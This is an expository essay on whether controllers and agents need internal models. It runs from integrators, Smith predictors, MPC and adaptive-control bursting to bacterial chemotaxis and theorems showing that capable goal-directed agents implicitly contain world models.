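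Switching controllers appear to be an exception to the principle. Suppose the cart's motor runs at 3 volts forwards whenever the cart is behind its mark and 3 volts backwards whenever it is ahead. If the switch worked infinitely fast, it would alternate between the two voltages so that their average cancelled the belt's motion, and the cart would stay exactly on its mark against any pattern of belt speeds below 6 centimetres a second. The controller would need neither an integrator nor an oscillator. The proof doesn't apply because the output at zero error isn't a single value. No real switch is infinitely fast, but one that took a hundredth of a second to respond would still keep the cart within about a tenth of a centimetre of its mark on the steady belt. Wonham suggests that someone might extend his approach to switching controllers, so they may not remain an exception.

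### Is an integrator a model of a constant disturbance?

The integrator can reasonably be called a model, because its value settles at whatever offsets the disturbance and moves to a new value when the disturbance changes. Sontag describes the internal model as producing a "best guess" of the external input from the error. The integrator would keep its guess even if a fault made the error signal read zero. Its cart would go on supplying 2 volts to the motor and stay in place as long as the belt kept its speed, whereas the proportional cart's motor would stop and the belt would carry that cart away. The cart with the oscillator would keep varying its motor's output in time with the belt, even though it could no longer detect the belt's motion. Sontag suggests that the body's daily clock might be an internal model of day and night in this sense.

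The case against calling the integrator a model is that it holds so little information about what it is supposed to model. As with the cart's position, nobody can work out the belt's speed from the integrator without knowing about the wheels. The integrator also doesn't distinguish between causes. If the belt stands still and the mark moves forwards at 4 centimetres a second, the error follows the same equation as before and the integrator again settles at 2. The same part would do the same job in a cruise control on a long hill, because it suits anything that stays constant.

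Ruffini explains that the internal model principle requires a copy of whatever generates the signal, and that a designer uses knowledge of the plant only to make the loop stable and shape its response. The copy isn't a model of the plant, although people often cite the principle as if it were about the plant. In the simple equations for the cart, both extra terms remove the error for wheels of any size, provided the motor's wires are the right way round.

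Kennaway's definition of a model requires signals that relate to one another as the things outside do. The integrator is a single number, so it can be a model only in the trivial way that the bend in a thermostat's strip is. The oscillator has two numbers, u and v. Once it has settled, u is proportional to the belt's speed and v to the rate at which that speed is changing, so u and v are related just as the speed and its rate of change are. By Kennaway's standard, that is a small model of the belt's motion. Except with the idealised switch, the cart couldn't cancel the swing completely and robustly without something like it. Kennaway should therefore accept that some tasks require a model.

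But these tasks are demanding, and Kennaway objects that they never arise. He says the principle assumes perfectly known disturbances and perfect control, and that neither assumption is even approximately true in practice. In his view, a control system exists to counteract disturbances when the designer knows only a few general facts about them, such as their typical size and how fast they change. His complaint about known disturbances is a little unfair. The designer of an integrator only needs to know that the belt's speed is steady, not what it is, and the oscillator likewise works for a swing of any size and timing. He is right about perfect control. No belt holds its speed exactly for ever, and a controller that only has to stay within half a centimetre of its mark needs neither the integrator nor the oscillator. If the designer knows only the belt's top speed, the proportional rule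 even guarantees a smaller maximum error, 0.4 centimetres against 0.59.

The principle is proved only for perfect controllers, and an old thermostat or a proportional cruise control works without being perfect. The principle therefore doesn't refute his first claim, that some working controllers contain no model of what they control.

### What the proof assumes

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, separated the assumptions behind Wonham's general version. Baltieri had earlier written out the imaginary agent for the steam governor. The new paper lists four assumptions:

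1. The environment runs by itself and affects the plant. The controller also affects the plant, and receives information only from the plant.
2. Wherever the whole system starts, it eventually reaches the target states and stays there.
3. Once the system is on target, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.
4. Once the system has settled, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the plant and controller.

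Under the third assumption, the controller runs on its own when the error is zero. Baltieri and colleagues point out that many ordinary controllers violate this assumption. If the target includes a margin for error and there is noise, the controller has to keep reacting to the noise to stay within the margin. They also find the fourth assumption hard to motivate in practice, although it is the core of the traditional result.

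A thermostat with thresholds of 20 and 21 degrees violates both conditions. While the room is within its limits, whether the switch stays on depends on the temperature, so the thermostat isn't running by itself. The room also cycles in perfectly steady weather, so one state of the environment occurs with several states of the room and switch. The cart with the integrator does better, because for each steady belt speed it settles at one position and one voltage.

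Baltieri and colleagues say that one system models another if you can label every state of the second with a state of the first so that the labels stay correct as both systems move forward a step. Every state of the model must serve as a label. A model may leave out most of the detail of the system it models. If a belt cycles through four speeds, a four-position dial that turns in step with it is a model of the belt, and so is a lamp that is on at odd steps and off at even ones.

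An integrator needs to do almost nothing to meet this definition. When the belt is steady and the error is zero, neither the belt's speed nor the voltage changes, so any pairing of speeds with voltages stays correct, even one that matches the fastest belts with the lowest voltages. The integrator is useful because 2 volts is the right voltage, but that follows from the assumption that control succeeds, not from the definition of a model.

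The first three assumptions imply that the controller models the whole system, including the plant and itself. Adding the fourth gives the traditional conclusion that the controller models only the environment. In both cases, the claim that the controller models something belongs to an outside description, such as a designer's. Baltieri and colleagues contrast this with a model that is a working part of the controller. They also quote Wonham's early remark that the environment in these proofs is a "convenient fiction". It lets a designer specify which disturbances the controller has to cancel, and need not resemble the mechanism that produces them.

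Their main result connects this kind of model with Bayesian reasoning. They read each state of the controller as a belief, represented by a list of the environment states that could go with it. As the controller changes state, its list changes in a way that is consistent with a version of Bayesian filtering that uses lists of possibilities instead of probabilities. Bayesian filtering is the family of methods that includes the Kalman filter. Virgo, Biehl and Baltieri later used similar lists to interpret all good regulators.

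But this filtering is very limited, because the next list follows from the present one whatever the controller observes. It is like tracking the tide from a printed table without looking at the sea. This fairly describes the cart with the oscillator, since its sensor always gives the same reading once the cart has settled. The result doesn't cover the period before that, when errors bring the oscillator into step with the belt. The controller takes in new information about the disturbance only during that period, so that is the part someone looking for reasoning would most want to explain.

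Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the internal model principle uses a special case of the more general notion of a model found in Bayesian filtering. Someone who cites the principle to show that brains must be Bayesian reasoners is relying on a theorem about the case in which the reasoner can ignore its senses. Wonham begins his 2018 paper with the psychologist Kenneth Craik's idea that the mind contains a working model of reality, but cautions at the end that his theorem represents only a primitive kind of "intelligence" and leaves learning and adaptation open.

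### An integrator in a bacterium

*E. coli*, the bacterium whose tumbling search for food gave Powers his method of reorganization, contains an integrator that nobody designed. To detect a rise in a nutrient against both weak and strong backgrounds, it has to adjust to each new level, so that its tumbling returns to the usual rate while the nutrient is still there. According to *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, a chapter of the online textbook Biocircuits, this adjustment, called adaptation, works over a more than 100,000-fold range of concentrations.

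The controlled variable is the activity of the cell's receptors, which makes it tumble, and the nutrient is the disturbance. The nutrient binds to the receptors and lowers their activity at once. An enzyme called CheR slowly attaches small chemical tags, called methyl groups, which raise the activity again. Another enzyme, CheB, removes them. In the model that explains exact adaptation, CheR works at a constant rate because there is so little of it, while CheB removes tags only from active receptors. In the simplest form, with m for the number of tags and A for the activity,

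dm/dt = v − wA

where v and w depend on the amounts of the two enzymes. The number of tags can stop changing only when A equals v/w, whatever the nutrient level. The tags therefore add up the difference between the activity and this value, which is exactly what an integral term does. The reference is v/w, although no part of the cell stores it as a separate signal.

If CheB also removed tags from inactive receptors, the activity could still return to its old value, but only if the cell had exactly the right amounts of both enzymes for that particular change in nutrient. This resembles the cart with a fixed 2 volts added to its rule. One can therefore test for an integrator by changing the amount of an enzyme and checking whether the activity still returns exactly to its old value.

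Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999) did this with bacteria in which they could vary the amount of CheR. They added a large dose of nutrient and timed how long the tumbling took to recover. The table shows some of the results, as Biocircuits read them from the published graphs. A precision of 1 means that the tumbling rate after recovery was the same as before the dose.

| CheR (normal = 1) | Minutes to adapt | Tumbles per second | Precision |
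|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 22 | 0.19 | 1.13 |
| 1.2 | 9 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| 3.3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 5.7 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.98 |

The time to adapt fell by a factor of about 22 and the usual tumbling rate more than tripled, but precision stayed near 1 and showed no clear trend. An integrator would produce this pattern, since the enzymes set the reference and the speed of recovery but not whether recovery is complete. Bacteria with no CheR didn't tumble. Precision varied too much, from 0.82 to 1.16 across all measurements, to show that adaptation is perfect, but a mechanism that depended on a finely balanced amount of CheR would have done much worse.

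Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, showed that the leading model of bacterial chemotaxis contained integral control. They argued that any cell that adapts perfectly and robustly needs some form of it. This requirement is the internal model principle for constant disturbances.

Later measurements found that the adaptation is often far from perfect. Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014), in *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, tested several nutrients and found that recovery became less complete as the dose increased. This is probably because each receptor has only four or five places for tags, which limits how far the integrator can compensate. In their simulations, bacteria that recovered at least about 60 percent of their activity moved towards food almost as quickly as those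 that adapted perfectly, but gathered less tightly around the richest spot. Adaptation to serine and cysteine failed at roughly the concentrations that slow the cells' growth. Neumann and colleagues speculate that this failure may be useful because it keeps the bacteria from collecting where the nutrient would harm them.

In *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network*, Kargeti, Kalita and colleagues (2025) tested whether bacteria can manage without the integrator. They deleted the gene for CheR and grew the bacteria on soft agar for 30 rounds, each time selecting those that spread furthest. The original mutants hardly spread at all. Their descendants spread about half as far as ordinary *E. coli* and also drifted towards nutrients in liquid, apparently without short-term adaptation in their receptors. Part of the gain in spreading came from faster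 swimming, so the figure of one half probably overstates their ability to steer. Ordinary bacteria also spread further after similar selection, and the evolved mutants spread only about 30 percent as far as those bacteria. The integrator clearly helps *E. coli* a great deal, but a bacterium can find its way towards food without one.

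## When does a controller work better with a model inside it?

Most controllers don't have to cancel a disturbance perfectly, so the internal model principle doesn't settle whether a model would improve their performance. A model is most obviously useful when the controller's information arrives late. Goodwin, Graebe and Salgado (2000) call delay the most common structural limit in process control, because material takes time to travel. A thermometer ten metres down a pipe, for example, measures water that left the heater some time ago.

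### Why delay limits the gain

Suppose the cart's sensor takes T seconds to report a position. With the belt switched off and p measured from the mark, the proportional rule gives

dp/dt = −kc·p(t − T)

The cart settles only if kc·T is less than π/2, or about 1.57. With kc at 10, as before, the delay must be shorter than 0.157 seconds. If the sensor takes 0.2 seconds, kc has to stay below 7.85.

At the limit, the delay is a quarter of a cycle, and the cart swings back and forth across its mark. When it passes the mark going forwards, the latest report dates from the moment it was furthest behind, so the motor is driving forwards hardest just when it should stop. The cart overruns the mark by as much as it had fallen short, and the same thing happens on the way back. With a higher gain, every swing is larger than the last. Frank (2018), in *Control Theory Tutorial*, plots the limit for the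 same kind of loop and shows that a shorter delay is enough to make the loop unstable when the gain is higher.

A designer has to stay well below this limit, because near it the cart takes a long time to stop swinging. The cart avoids overshoot only if kc·T is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, that would limit kc to 1.84, and on the steady belt the cart would rest 2.2 centimetres short of its mark instead of 0.4. Nerve signals take time too, so feedback in human movement faces the same limit.

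### The Smith predictor

In 1957 an engineer named Smith proposed a controller that makes up for the delay by keeping a record of its own recent outputs. The cart's sensor can't yet show what the motor did in the last 0.2 seconds, but the controller can calculate it from the voltages it sent and the size of the wheels:

calculated position = p(t − 0.2) + 2 × (the integral of o over the last 0.2 seconds)

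The controller then applies the old rule, o = 5(r − p), to the calculated position. Its model contains two numbers, 2 for the wheels and 0.2 for the delay. The controller also has a signal for the cart's current position, separate from the sensor's reading, so it has a model by Kennaway's definition.

Suppose the belt is off and somebody moves the mark 10 centimetres forwards. Without the predictor, a cart with kc at 10 would overshoot by more each time. With the predictor, the motor slows as the calculated position nears the mark, and the cart moves exactly as it would with no delay. By the time the sensor first reports any movement, the cart has covered 86 percent of the distance.

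The predictor is much less useful against the belt, which isn't in its model. On the steady belt the cart rests 1.2 centimetres short of its mark, and adding an integral term to the rule still leaves it 0.8 centimetres short. *Predictive Control*, a textbook chapter, derives this leftover error for plants that, like the cart, accumulate the controller's output. A plain proportional-integral controller with a low enough gain would remove the error without any model. The chapter also describes modified predictors that remove the error by estimating the disturbance. For plants that settle by themselves, it finds that a simplified Smith predictor handles disturbances no better than an equally robust PID controller, and that the predictor's main advantage is in following changes of reference.

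The predictor also depends on an accurate model. With kc at 10, the cart stays stable until the real delay reaches about half a second. But a predictor is useful because it lets the designer raise the gain, and with kc at 50, the cart becomes unstable if the real delay is about 15 percent longer or shorter than the assumed 0.2 seconds. Errors in wheel size matter less, and the cart stays stable even if the wheels are twice the assumed size. Goodwin and colleagues likewise warn that errors in the delay are especially troublesome. In one example in *Predictive Control*, where the delay is eight times the plant's time constant, a 7 percent increase in the delay makes the loop unstable.

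Engineers have therefore disagreed about whether the predictor is worth using. In *Should we forget the Smith Predictor?*, Grimholt and Skogestad call it a myth that plants with long delays need one. They compared it with PID control, requiring the same robustness of both. The predictor did only slightly better even on a pure-delay plant, and PID was generally better on other simple plants.

### Acting on a measured disturbance

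A feedforward controller needs a model of how both the disturbance and the controller's output affect the controlled variable. For the cart, this model reduces to the rule that the right voltage is half the belt's speed.

This rule works very well alongside feedback. With feedback alone, the cart with the 0.2-second delay and a cautious kc of 2.5 rests 1.6 centimetres short of its mark on the steady belt. If a sensor that reads 4.1 centimetres a second instead of 4 supplies the feedforward, feedback only has to correct the remaining 0.1 centimetres a second, and the cart rests 0.04 centimetres from its mark. The motor also starts as soon as the belt does, rather than after the cart has slipped.

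Schuster's *Multivariable Robust Control* (2025) explains why feedback can often manage without feedforward. Perfect feedforward requires the inverse of the plant, a rule that works back from the desired effect to the output that produces it. But strong feedback produces practically the same output by itself, even with a very simple controller. This is why the cart with no delay arrived at about the right voltage for wheels of three different sizes. Delay prevents feedback from being strong enough to do this against fast disturbances, so a model is more useful there. Using one this way requires a sensor for each disturbance, and someone has to correct the model when the plant changes.

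### Planning within limits

A model can help a controller decide when to turn a boiler on, although, as Kennaway pointed out, it can't make the boiler warm a room any faster. Suppose a house cools to 15 degrees overnight, the boiler warms it by 2 degrees an hour, and the family wants it at 20 degrees by seven in the morning. If a thermostat's reference rises to 20 at seven, the house won't reach that temperature until half past nine. A controller that stores the boiler's heating rate can start the boiler at half past four, so the house is warm by seven.

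Model predictive control (MPC) does this kind of planning continuously. At each step, the controller

1. uses a model of the plant to forecast how the controlled variable would respond to different sequences of outputs
2. finds the sequence that gives the smallest errors, usually with a penalty for abrupt changes, while respecting limits such as the boiler's maximum power
3. carries out only the beginning of that sequence, then takes a new reading and plans again.

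The model represents how the plant responds to the controller's output over the whole forecast period, and the controller also stores the limits. The controller can handle many outputs and controlled variables at once, so it can account for a valve that affects three temperatures.

Without limits, this calculation may add nothing. *Predictive Control* works through MPC for a simple plant with no limits and no penalty on the output, and the result is an ordinary proportional-integral rule. Similarly, the forecasting cart's one-step plan reduced to the proportional rule. In such cases an engineer can do the algebra once and leave the model out of the device.

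MPC also costs more to run and maintain. *Give us PID controllers and we can control the world* (Hägglund and Guzmán, 2024) gives the example of replacing a worn sensor with a slightly different one. In a plant run by PID controllers, the staff switch one or two loops to manual, fit the sensor, retune and switch back. With MPC, someone has to update the model, and the plant often has to hire a consultant to do it. MPC's designers also have to work to guarantee stability, because it looks only a limited time ahead.

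### Why good control spoils a model

An adaptive controller estimates the plant's properties as it runs, so nobody has to call in a consultant. Its designer chooses the form of the model, and the controller finds the values of its parameters. However, the controller can learn less about the plant as its control improves.

Take an incubator that has to stay 10 degrees warmer than the room. Each minute it loses half of its extra warmth, and each unit of heater power, u, adds one degree. If y is the extra warmth,

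next y = a·y + b·u, with a = 0.5 and b = 1

The controller starts without these values. It keeps estimates of a and b and uses them to set the power to (10 − a·y)/b, which should bring y to 10 if the estimates are right.

Once the incubator is steady at 10 degrees, with the heater at 5, every reading gives the same equation:

10a + 5b = 10

The true values satisfy it, but so do 0.7 and 0.6, or 0.9 and 0.2. Small random disturbances keep shifting the estimates, and the data can't stop them from drifting from one such pair to another. This does no harm at first, since the incubator stays at 10 degrees with any of these pairs until something disturbs it. But once the estimates pass 0.75 and 0.5, the controller overshoots by more than the original error. With 0.9 and 0.2, a reading of 10.1 leads to 9.6 a minute later and then to 11.6.

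The failure also provides the missing information, because the drop from 10.1 to 9.6 gives the controller a second equation, 10.1a + 4.55b = 9.6. Only a = 0.5 and b = 1 satisfy both equations. The controller corrects its estimates, the temperature settles, and the drift begins again.

Engineers call these episodes bursting. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) gives a similar example and states that bursting can affect any system that tries to identify a plant while controlling it. To be sure of learning the right numbers, the controller needs signals that keep varying in enough different ways, a condition called persistent excitation. According to the review, an adaptive controller can also reach its target without learning the right numbers, which supports Kennaway's case.

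Kennaway found bursting particularly striking. He attributed it to the control loop removing some of the plant's freedom to vary, so observing the plant under control doesn't reveal how it behaves without control. A statistician looking for causes in data from a good controller has much the same problem. There are theorems about this, as Kennaway expected. *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) describes how bursting arises in a wide class of estimation methods and derives a limit on their worst-case performance.

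Anderson's *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (2005) treats bursting as one of several failures that engineers had to explain and prevent before anyone could trust adaptive control. One remedy is to disturb the plant on purpose, for example by varying the incubator's temperature a little, though this makes control slightly worse. The most thorough version, called dual control, balances how much each action would reveal about the plant against its effect on the error. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Adaptive Control*, find the idea very interesting but "unfortunately very complicated", because the controller must track a probability distribution over the plant's state and properties.

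An easier remedy is to keep pulling the estimates towards a fixed initial guess, so that they can't wander far when the data are uninformative. *MHE under parametric uncertainty* (2023) shows that without it, the estimates drift and burst even in a standard modern method that repeatedly fits a model to a window of recent data, and uses the remedy to fix this. The incubator would then be safe as long as the initial guess was reasonable, so the designer would again be supplying part of the model.

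### What engineers use

Kennaway's boldest claim about models was that people greatly overestimate the benefit of putting them in controllers. Control engineers, at least, don't seem to overestimate it. According to Hägglund and Guzmán, PID makes up more than 90 percent of industrial control. They say that researchers in the 1970s and 1980s expected adaptive controllers to replace it, but these weren't robust and are now rare in industry.

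The International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC, 2019) surveyed its industry committee, which has about 80 members, most of them from industry. The table gives the percentage who thought each method had a high impact in 2018 and the percentage who expected it to have one five years later.

| Method | High impact in 2018 | Expected after five years |
|---|---|---|
| PID control | 91 | 78 |
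| System identification (building models from data) | 65 | 72 |
| Model predictive control | 62 | 85 |
| Adaptive control | 18 | 44 |

These are opinions, and the forecasts may have been hopeful. But the survey is a useful corrective to the 90 percent figure, which understates the importance of models because one predictive controller may supervise many PID loops. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) describes this arrangement, in which MPC sets the references and the PID controllers follow them, generally without a model of the process. It adds that a plant usually needs an upper layer of this kind to make a significant economic difference. The arrangement resembles Powers's hierarchy, except that the upper level makes plans.

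PID is also popular because plant staff understand it, so its popularity doesn't prove that models wouldn't improve control. Hägglund and Guzmán report a better test, in which other researchers compared PID with the best possible linear controllers of any complexity on 124 simulated industrial processes. With the same safety margins, the more complex controllers never reduced the total error after a disturbance by more than half. Smith predictors are linear controllers, so the same limit applies to them on these processes. But halving the error would be valuable in some plants, so Hägglund and Guzmán, who wrote for a conference on PID control, are a little quick to call PID "almost optimal".

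Kennaway is therefore roughly right about single loops with one controlled variable and no troublesome limits, which include thermostats, cruise controls and most factory loops. He is wrong if he means that models seldom help anywhere. Even Hägglund and Guzmán recommend MPC for large plants with many interacting variables and constraints. People who know the good regulator theorem only by its title are more likely to greatly overestimate models than people who build regulators.

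### Robots that learn by trial

Legged robots are harder to control than most factory processes because they have many joints and their feet keep gaining and losing contact with the ground. Roboticists now mostly use either MPC or reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The trained network, called a policy, turns sensor readings into actions without running a separate model of the robot.

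*RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion* (2026) calls model predictive control (MPC) the most successful model-based method for walking, and credits its constant replanning and explicit handling of constraints. *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025) agrees that MPC produces robust walking on flat ground, but says it depends heavily on accurate estimates of the robot's position and motion, which are hard to get outdoors. *CTBC* (2025), on climbing stairs without vision, also criticizes MPC's need for accurate models, and cites a learned policy that took a two-legged robot up real stairs using only its sense of its own body. All three papers propose learned or partly learned methods and are summarizing earlier work here, so their remarks are better evidence of opinion in the field than of a measured difference.

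Learned policies usually depend on simple feedback too. According to *Dynamic Adaptive Legged Locomotion Policy via Decoupling Reaction Force Control* (2025), the policy normally chooses a target angle for each joint, and a proportional-derivative controller turns the error into a torque. Archy's upper controllers set references for its joints in much the same way.

In *Leveling the Playing Field* (2025), Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues carefully compared learned policies with a conventional controller on simulated drones. The conventional controller used two nested feedback loops, one for position and one for tilt, with feedforward from the planned path. It contained a little knowledge of the drone's physics but didn't plan ahead, and they didn't test MPC. They noted that earlier studies had favoured learning. Those studies trained a policy for the exact task, then compared it with a hand-tuned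 conventional controller that was often tuned for hovering and lacked feedforward.

The gap shrank when both methods had the same objective, practice data and information about the path ahead. The typical position error was 11.9 centimetres for the policy and 15.8 for the conventional controller. When the drone carried an arm, the errors were 11.8 and 13.6 centimetres. The policy recovered faster from large displacements, while the conventional controller settled closer to the path. In a ball-catching test that gave the drone 0.79 seconds, the policy caught 65 percent of the balls and the conventional controller caught 30 percent. With two seconds, both caught nearly all.

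The policy had learned from 200 million steps in a simulator, which is a very detailed model of the drone. The finished policy doesn't run the simulator, but its performance depends on the simulator's accuracy. Kunapuli and colleagues showed this by preparing both controllers in a simpler simulator that left out the delays and limits of real motors, then testing them with those effects included. The policy's typical error was 86 centimetres, compared with 16 for a policy trained with realistic motors. The conventional controller's error was 23 centimetres when prepared in the simpler simulator and 18 when prepared with realistic motors. Mistakes in the model therefore did more damage to the learned policy than to the conventional controller, which had only a few feedback gains to tune.

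A policy is also tied to the reward it learned from. *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (2025) says that this limits the policy to the behaviour it learned in training and makes it hard to change its objective later. A planner with a model can switch to a new objective as soon as somebody changes what it minimises, although on legged robots the model usually has to be simplified to keep the calculation fast enough.

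## Do agents that pursue many goals need a model of the world?

A planner with a model can pursue a new goal as soon as someone sets one, whereas a thermostat always does the same job. This suggests that models matter most to agents whose goals change. Two groups of theorems make this idea precise. One concerns what a regulator must store before it receives its task, and the other what can be inferred from the choices of an agent that can pursue many goals.

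### Remembering before the task is known

After criticising the original good regulator theorem, Wentworth set the regulator a harder problem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. The regulator first receives some data, X, about the state of a system, S, and keeps only a summary, M. It then receives a second piece of information, Y, which specifies its task, and has to choose its action using only M and Y.

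Suppose a controller monitors a pump all night and decides in the morning whether to stop it for an inspection. S is whether the pump is worn. X is a thousand vibration readings, which imply a 10, 30, 60 or 90 percent chance of wear, depending on the night. Y is the cost of an inspection that morning divided by the cost of a breakdown. If a worn pump always breaks down unless somebody inspects it, the controller should order an inspection whenever the chance of wear is higher than Y.

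| Price of inspection | 10% chance of wear | 30% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Run | Inspect | Inspect | Inspect |
| 0.5 | Run | Run | Inspect | Inspect |
| 0.75 | Run | Run | Run | Inspect |

The controller can reduce the whole night to one bit if the price is always 0.5. But if all three prices can occur, it has to tell all four kinds of night apart, because any two columns differ in at least one row.

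Wentworth's main condition is that whenever two sets of data imply different probabilities for the state of the system, at least one possible task calls for different actions. He also assumes that the regulator acts optimally and stores as little as it can. Its summary then has exactly one value for each distinct set of probabilities. The summary must distinguish two nights whose data imply different probabilities, because they call for different actions at some price. If the probabilities are the same, so is the best action at every price, and a minimal summary doesn't distinguish the nights.

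Unlike the original theorem, this one is about something inside the regulator, but it doesn't specify what form the summary takes. The pump controller could store its four values as the letters A to D, and you could learn that D meant 90 percent only by watching how the controller used it. By Kennaway's definition, a single letter is no more a model than the bend in a thermostat's strip. With ten separate pumps and tasks that might concern any of them, the summary needs about a million values. It would be natural to store these as ten signals, one for each pump. That would be a model in Kennaway's sense, although the theorem doesn't require this arrangement.

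Wentworth's theorem applies only when the useful data are no longer available by the time the task arrives. A thermostat with a dial also receives its task late, when somebody turns the dial, but it can still measure the room's temperature then, so it doesn't need to have stored any earlier data.

### Reading probabilities from choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) respond to Brooks, the roboticist who developed subsumption and thought the world could serve as its own model. They prove that anyone who can question a sufficiently capable agent about its choices can reconstruct how the agent's environment works.

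They assume an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent always knows the current state and has at least two actions. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A world model, in their sense, is a list of these probabilities, each correct to within some margin.

A goal is a state to reach now, at the next step, or eventually. Goals can be combined into sequences or alternatives, such as fixing a machine or finding an engineer. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent's policy is a fixed rule that maps a goal and the history so far to an action.

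Regret is how far an agent falls short of the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues express it as a failure rate, δ. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent succeeds 80 percent of the time, a δ of 0.25 requires the agent to succeed at least 60 percent of the time.

To see how the proof works, imagine a robot and a sticky door that opens on 30 percent of pushes. You don't know this figure and can't look inside the robot, but you can give it goals. You tell it to do either of two things:

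- press a red button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times
- press a blue button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times.

The robot has to commit itself by pressing a button before it has pushed the door at all. Its best choice depends on k:

| k | Chance of success with red | Chance of success with blue | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Blue |
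| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Blue |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Red |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Red |

An ideal robot switches from blue to red at k = 3, so you can infer that the door opens on roughly three pushes in ten. With a hundred pushes instead of ten, it would switch at k = 30, which gives a finer estimate. An imperfect robot is less informative because, if δ is 0.5 for example, it might switch at 2, 3 or 4.

Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the whole list of probabilities. For a true probability P and an estimate P̂, the error is at most

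|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

A hundred pushes make a goal of depth 201, because each push takes two sub-goals and the button takes one. If δ is 0.2, the estimate for the door is off by at most 0.05, and even if δ is 0.9, it is off by at most 0.15. For an event that happens once in a thousand tries, the limit with a δ of 0.2 is 0.0035. That is larger than the event's probability of 0.001, so the agent might do well enough while treating the event as impossible.

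A range of goals matters because a single rule, like the gain of the cart on the treadmill, fits many combinations of wheels and goals. Here the investigator chooses and varies the goals, and only one set of probabilities fits all the answers.

The result is also stronger than the claim that a steam governor has an implicit model, because the beliefs attributed to the governor may be false. Richens and colleagues recover the true probabilities from the assumption that the agent succeeds, without assuming that it is rational or has beliefs.

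### Agents that look one step ahead

In the same paper, Richens and colleagues prove the opposite for agents that care only about the next step. Even if such an agent is perfect, its choices provide no information that would narrow down any transition probability. Suppose the robot can push or pull, and only has to maximise the chance that the door is open a moment from now. It needs to know that pushing is better, but it will push whether that works 30 percent of the time or 90 percent, so the figure can't be worked out from its choices.

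The agent's choices normally reveal which action is better, and that is information about the world too. But Kennaway already grants that a thermostat's designer needs this kind of information.

### What the experiment recovered

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents at each level, and then queried them with goals of increasing depth. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

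| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. Low average regret was still enough for the method to work.

However, these agents were built to use a model. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with those estimates. With 10,000 steps spread over 100 combinations of state and action, an agent would have tried each combination about a hundred times, and an estimate of a probability near 0.2 from a hundred tries is typically wrong by about 0.03. The remaining error is therefore about what one would expect from the agents' own estimation errors. The experiment shows that the questions can recover a model from agents known to have one,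 but it didn't test agents built without one.

### Random, blind and uneven agents

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The first is that the agent never acts at random. An agent that does may press red sometimes and blue at other times, so the investigator has to look at which button it presses more often. This works only if δ is below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin for every choice would still achieve at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker. For the door with a hundred pushes and a δ of 0.2, the largest possible error rises from 0.05 to 0.08.

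Cifuentes also shows that much simpler questions are enough. You can ask the robot to choose between the door opening on one push and the door staying shut for several pushes in a row. An ideal robot prefers three failures in a row, which have a probability of 0.34, to one success, which has a probability of 0.30. But it prefers one success to four failures in a row, which have a probability of 0.24. Those two answers place the probability that the door opens on a given push between 0.28 and 0.32.

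The other assumption is that the agent can always see what state it is in, but the theorem holds even if the agent is blind. The goals have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually come to the door and push it often enough. Only the first choice, between the buttons, takes any knowledge. Cifuentes points out that such an agent could achieve a goal without finding out that it had, and that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false.

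The model is needed for decisions that feedback can't guide in time. A feedback controller can reach the door by persisting, but choosing the button requires knowing the odds, because the choice is final and comes before there is any error to correct. The pump controller has the reverse problem, since its evidence is gone before its task arrives. Feedback couldn't help the cart for a similar reason, because its sensor reported too late.

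A more serious doubt concerns the demand for competence at every goal, because small shortfalls multiply. An agent that manages each of a hundred independent sub-goals 95 percent as well as possible will complete the whole sequence less than 1 percent as often as the best agent. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) study a common type of agent, which chooses its actions from the current state and goal without randomness. They prove that no imperfect agent of this type can keep its failure rate below any fixed level short of total failure as goals get deeper. The theorem of Richens and colleagues still holds, since it concerns goals up to a given depth. But Richens and colleagues also say that even an agent with a high failure rate will yield an arbitrarily accurate model if the goals are deep enough, and no imperfect agent of this type can stay below even a high failure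 rate as goals get deeper.

Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. If an agent does well on the goals that depend on a particular transition, its choices accurately reveal that transition's probability. For transitions where the agent does poorly, they prove that one can construct a false model of the world in which its choices would look good, so behaviour alone can't show what it knows. In a maze with 625 cells, their agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both lay at transitions that had passed the test. When it had to fetch a pen and paper from transitions that had failed, it wandered and got stuck in loops. The test requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it, so it is a way to audit an agent in a known environment. This agent, too, planned its route from an explicit model.

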